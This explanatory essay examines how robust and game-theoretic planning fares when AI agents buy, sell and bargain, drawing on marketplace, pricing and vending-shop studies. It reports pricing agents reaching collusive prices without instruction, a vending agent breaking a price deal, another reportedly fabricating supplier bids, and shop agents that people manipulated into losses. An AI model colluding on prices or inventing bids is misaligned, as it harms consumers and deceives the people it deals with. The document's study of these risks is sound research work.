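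Fraudsters behave much like the adversary in a robust MDP, which picks the worst case from a set of environment models. The weakness of this approach is that fraudsters look for whatever the designers left out of the set. Other AI agents can be buyers, sellers or fraudsters, and several may be copies of one model.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts failures by how they happen. It distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals fail to work together, from conflict between agents with different goals and from collusion, where agents cooperate at others' expense. It also lists seven risk factors, including network effects, selection pressures and problems of commitment and trust. Worst-case planning is mainly a defence against conflict. It doesn't help two agents settle on the same equilibrium, and it covers collusion only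 if the set of environments it considers includes joint behaviour.

### A market with AI on both sides

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market where AI agents represent both customers and businesses. Each customer's agent gets a request, such as a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. It searches, exchanges messages with businesses' agents and pays for an order. The researchers used a market with 33 customers and 99 businesses and another with 100 customers and 300 businesses, and ran each experiment five times. A customer's score for a purchase is

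U = V·F − P

V is the value of having the request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. A suitable meal at the average price of $10 therefore scores 10, an unsuitable one scores −10, and buying nothing scores 0.

A worst-case buyer that assumed any business might misdescribe its goods would buy nothing in this market. The language models bought anyway and usually gained by it. With an ordinary search tool, the leading commercial models of 2025 did better than a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible score when the researchers gave them the three best matches.

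But every model tended to take the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never choosing the third. This habit doesn't hurt a customer if the offers are equally good, but it is harmful because sellers would gain more by replying faster than by improving their products.

The simulated businesses couldn't act on that incentive because nobody in the market learned from earlier results. Transition probabilities measured there would describe sellers who hadn't yet discovered how the buyers choose. Sellers may behave differently once they learn. In work by Affonso described in *Institutional AI* (2026), platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents, and consumers lost out even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

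In *Magentic Marketplace*, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered customers' total score by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The other side's behavior did not cause these losses. Robust MDPs and Markov games don't usually allow for a planner that chooses worse when it has more options.

The researchers also gave some businesses manipulative descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several kinds of manipulation, and some descriptions often drew all of their payments. The risk of fraud therefore depends on the model behind the purchasing agent, so a company that changes models can't assume its old fraud estimates still apply.

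### High prices without an instruction to collude

Sellers' agents can push prices outside a buyer's uncertainty set without deceiving anyone. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces this research to Fish and colleagues, who tested whether language models would reach high prices without being told to collude.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the experiment to markets of four firms that may use different models. In each round, every firm i sets a price p_i and sells a quantity

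q_i = exp((2 − p_i)/0.25) / [ 1 + Σ_j exp((2 − p_j)/0.25) ]

Each unit costs 1 to make. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, every firm charges 1.33 and earns 0.08. If the four acted as a monopoly, they would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34, so each firm has an incentive to undercut the others.

Lee told the agents only to maximise long-run profit. They could see the last 20 rounds but couldn't communicate. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table shows some results from the last 50 rounds, with the firms' extra profit as a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

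| Firms' models | Share of the gap | Average price | Runs where prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT firms earned little because they usually set prices above even the monopoly level, which drove customers away. They were also the worst sellers in the table for a buyer. A purchasing agent used to competitive prices of about 1.33 would pay over 40 percent more on average if all its sellers switched to Claude agents, and almost twice as much if they switched to GPT agents. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning set as low as possible, so these figures may not apply to stronger models.

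Buying from sellers that use different models isn't a reliable remedy. Sellers captured an average of 31 percent of the gap in mixed markets and 40 percent in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market where each firm used a different model looks much better for buyers, but its p-value rises from 0.017 to 0.117 after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a written ban on collusion didn't reduce it, but outside enforcement did. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when some firms are less patient than others, because an impatient firm cares more about the immediate gain from undercutting.

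Lee's demand formula also shows what a seller planning for the worst case would do. If rivals may charge any price from zero upwards, the seller can guarantee itself only about 0.0006 per round. Each rival would then be selling below cost and losing about 0.33 per round, just to hold the seller's profit near zero. If rivals' prices below cost are excluded, the seller charges about 1.28 and guarantees itself 0.027, a third of the Nash profit.

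That cautious seller might do well among firms that keep their prices high. It would earn about 0.23 per round if the others stayed at 2.05, more than the 0.20 it would get by joining them, but only 0.07 if they all came down to 1.28. In Lee's runs, after the opening rounds, Claude and Gemini firms cut their prices immediately after a rival's new undercut only about one time in five. But an undercut could be as small as one cent, so this is weak evidence of how they would react to a drop from 2.05 to 1.28.

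### How do language models fare against algorithms with guarantees?

No published study has compared a robust-MDP agent with a game-theoretic one in a real deployment. The nearest evidence is a simulation without a robust-MDP planner, reported in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026).

In one experiment, a language-model seller competed against standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every sale. One of the algorithms, Exp3, has a worst-case guarantee that its average external regret will eventually shrink towards zero, whatever prices its rival charges. Over 2,000 rounds, the language model took 71 to 72 percent of the total profit against each of four algorithms, mainly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting.

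Exp3's guarantee applies to the long run. Algorithms that see only their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to reach competitive prices, and at one price an hour, 100,000 rounds would take over 11 years. The language model's advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that could also see the rival's price. One of them took 71 percent of the profit from a different version of the language-model seller over 300 rounds. Bichler and colleagues also point out that they measured external regret, not policy regret.

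Prices depended heavily on the information the agents received. Sellers that received a full history of rivals' prices kept prices high against copies of themselves, while those that received only a summary of their own results moved towards competitive prices. A purchasing agent could therefore face a different market after a seller changed one software setting, even if the seller's goals and model stayed the same.

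AI agents that can talk to one another don't necessarily keep their promises. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it made up supplier bids. A Stackelberg plan that treated such announcements as binding would fail immediately, and a supplier would be unwise to trust a rival bid quoted by an AI buyer.

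### Shops and bargains with real people

Unlike simulated customers, human customers get bored and play practical jokes. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. Weeks with a loss became rare. The shop got much better at serving people who wanted to buy something, but employees who tried to trick it still often succeeded. An average over all customers would hide this difference, because most sales were ordinary.

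The customers also changed. Employees grew tired of pressing for discounts and tried other tricks, and later made fewer attempts overall. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters run their own test. The reporters quickly manipulated the agent, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). An uncertainty set fitted to the quiet months in Anthropic's office would have been far too small to cover the reporters' behavior.

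Andon Labs, which built the shops with Anthropic, reports in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that every deployment usually faced more than one such attempt a day. Most deployments were at AI laboratories and technology companies, where many people enjoy testing a new system, so an ordinary shop might face fewer.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings with each other for a week without human approval of individual deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. A buyer agent that planned for the worst seller imaginable would have bought nothing.

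Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which nobody carried out the deals. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned some people the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. So if sellers upgrade their agents, a purchasing agent that relies on past prices can underestimate what it will have to pay, even though the goods and their owners are the same.

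People didn't notice the difference, rating deals by the two models 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. An owner who can't tell that an agent is bargaining badly has no reason to correct the agent's model of the other side. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. However, the traders were colleagues in a friendly market that Anthropic didn't try to make competitive.

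An agent can lose money even without a clever opponent. Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 in its first weeks. The agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suggested that it forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text the model could process at once. According to a conference page from AI Engineer (2026), the company also found the agent easy to fool, and profits improved modestly after a switch to a GPT model.

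The café's total loss doesn't show how much came from forgetting and how much from people taking advantage. Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulated year of running a vending business, has the same problem. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the test mixes adversarial suppliers with problems such as late deliveries, and that the headline score is an average over five runs. A designer would need to know the loss from each source, since better memory helps with forgetting and a better model of suppliers helps with being taken advantage of.

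Small businesses may also have too few customers to learn from. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents start real online businesses. In early December 2026, the project's page listed 15 businesses, all losing money, with a combined total of 12 sales. The methods for learning how people respond to each policy would need thousands of encounters to get started.

### Do copies of one model count as separate agents?

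Across all runs of Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini firms opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 Claude firms opened at exactly 2.50. A buyer that asked four Gemini sellers for an opening price would have learned no more than by asking one.

Copies can also share a mistake that hurts them all. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00, which left each firm with less than half the profit it would have made by competing. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A human competitor might have tried a lower price out of doubt or curiosity, but none of the four copies did so for long enough to move the market.

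Project Vend's second phase shows why a copy of the same model makes a weak supervisor. Anthropic gave the AI shopkeeper an AI manager to stop it giving away money. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Both agents were also ready to agree to a fixed price for a later delivery of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic attributes their shared blind spots to both agents running on the same model.

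A purchasing agent may gain little by having a copy of itself check its invoices, because the copy can approve the same fraud. Project Vend is only one case and doesn't show how often copies typically make the same mistake, but a planner needs evidence before it treats their mistakes as independent.

### Go programs and unfamiliar opponents

Training an agent against copies of itself has a related weakness, and the clearest example is the board game Go. Go is zero-sum, so planning for the worst opponent is equivalent to playing an equilibrium strategy. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, had become superhuman largely by playing against itself.

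*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. Training them took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. They won more than 99 percent of games when KataGo played without search, the step in which it looks ahead through possible moves, and more than 97 percent when it searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

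The opponents beat KataGo by finding positions that its training had hardly covered. They were not good at Go in general, since they lost to human amateurs. Human experts could learn their strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs. These results are consistent with the theory of zero-sum games, because an exact equilibrium strategy would have no such weakness, and self-play had not produced one.

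Training KataGo against these opponents didn't remove the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different neural network design. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

This history is discouraging for a purchasing agent that has to deal with fraudsters. Go has fixed rules, a small board and a clear winner, and the designers of Go programs knew from the start that every opponent would try to win. A shop's purchasing agent has none of those advantages, and even if it handled last year's fraud well, its uncertainty set may not include next year's.

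### How fast can behaviour leave the set?

Reports of data breaches in Japan show how quickly old estimates can fail. Companies there must report leaks of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026, but 830 in the first 16 days of October.

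A planner that assumed 200 reports a month, the top of the spring range, would have expected about 107 in 16 days. If the reports were independent and the rate stayed the same, the total would fall between about 87 and 127 in 95 percent of 16-day periods. The actual total was almost eight times the expected one. As with the corridor survey, more data from before the change wouldn't have helped.

Frequent updates would have helped a little. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 303 reports for September. A planner using this figure would have expected about 160 in the first 16 days of October, less than a fifth of the number that arrived.

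Some of the reports describe the same attack, because one attack on a cloud provider can expose the data of several companies. Companies also file them within a few days of discovering a breach, which may be long after it happened. Nippon.com says attackers are thought to have used AI tools in many of the cases, but the figures don't show how many, or how much of the rise AI caused.

A set wide enough to cover October would have looked absurd in the spring. The purchasing agent would have had to prepare for eight times as many breaches as in any recent month, and might have stopped sharing customers' details with most of its sellers. The shops would have lost sales every week for half a year before the caution proved useful.
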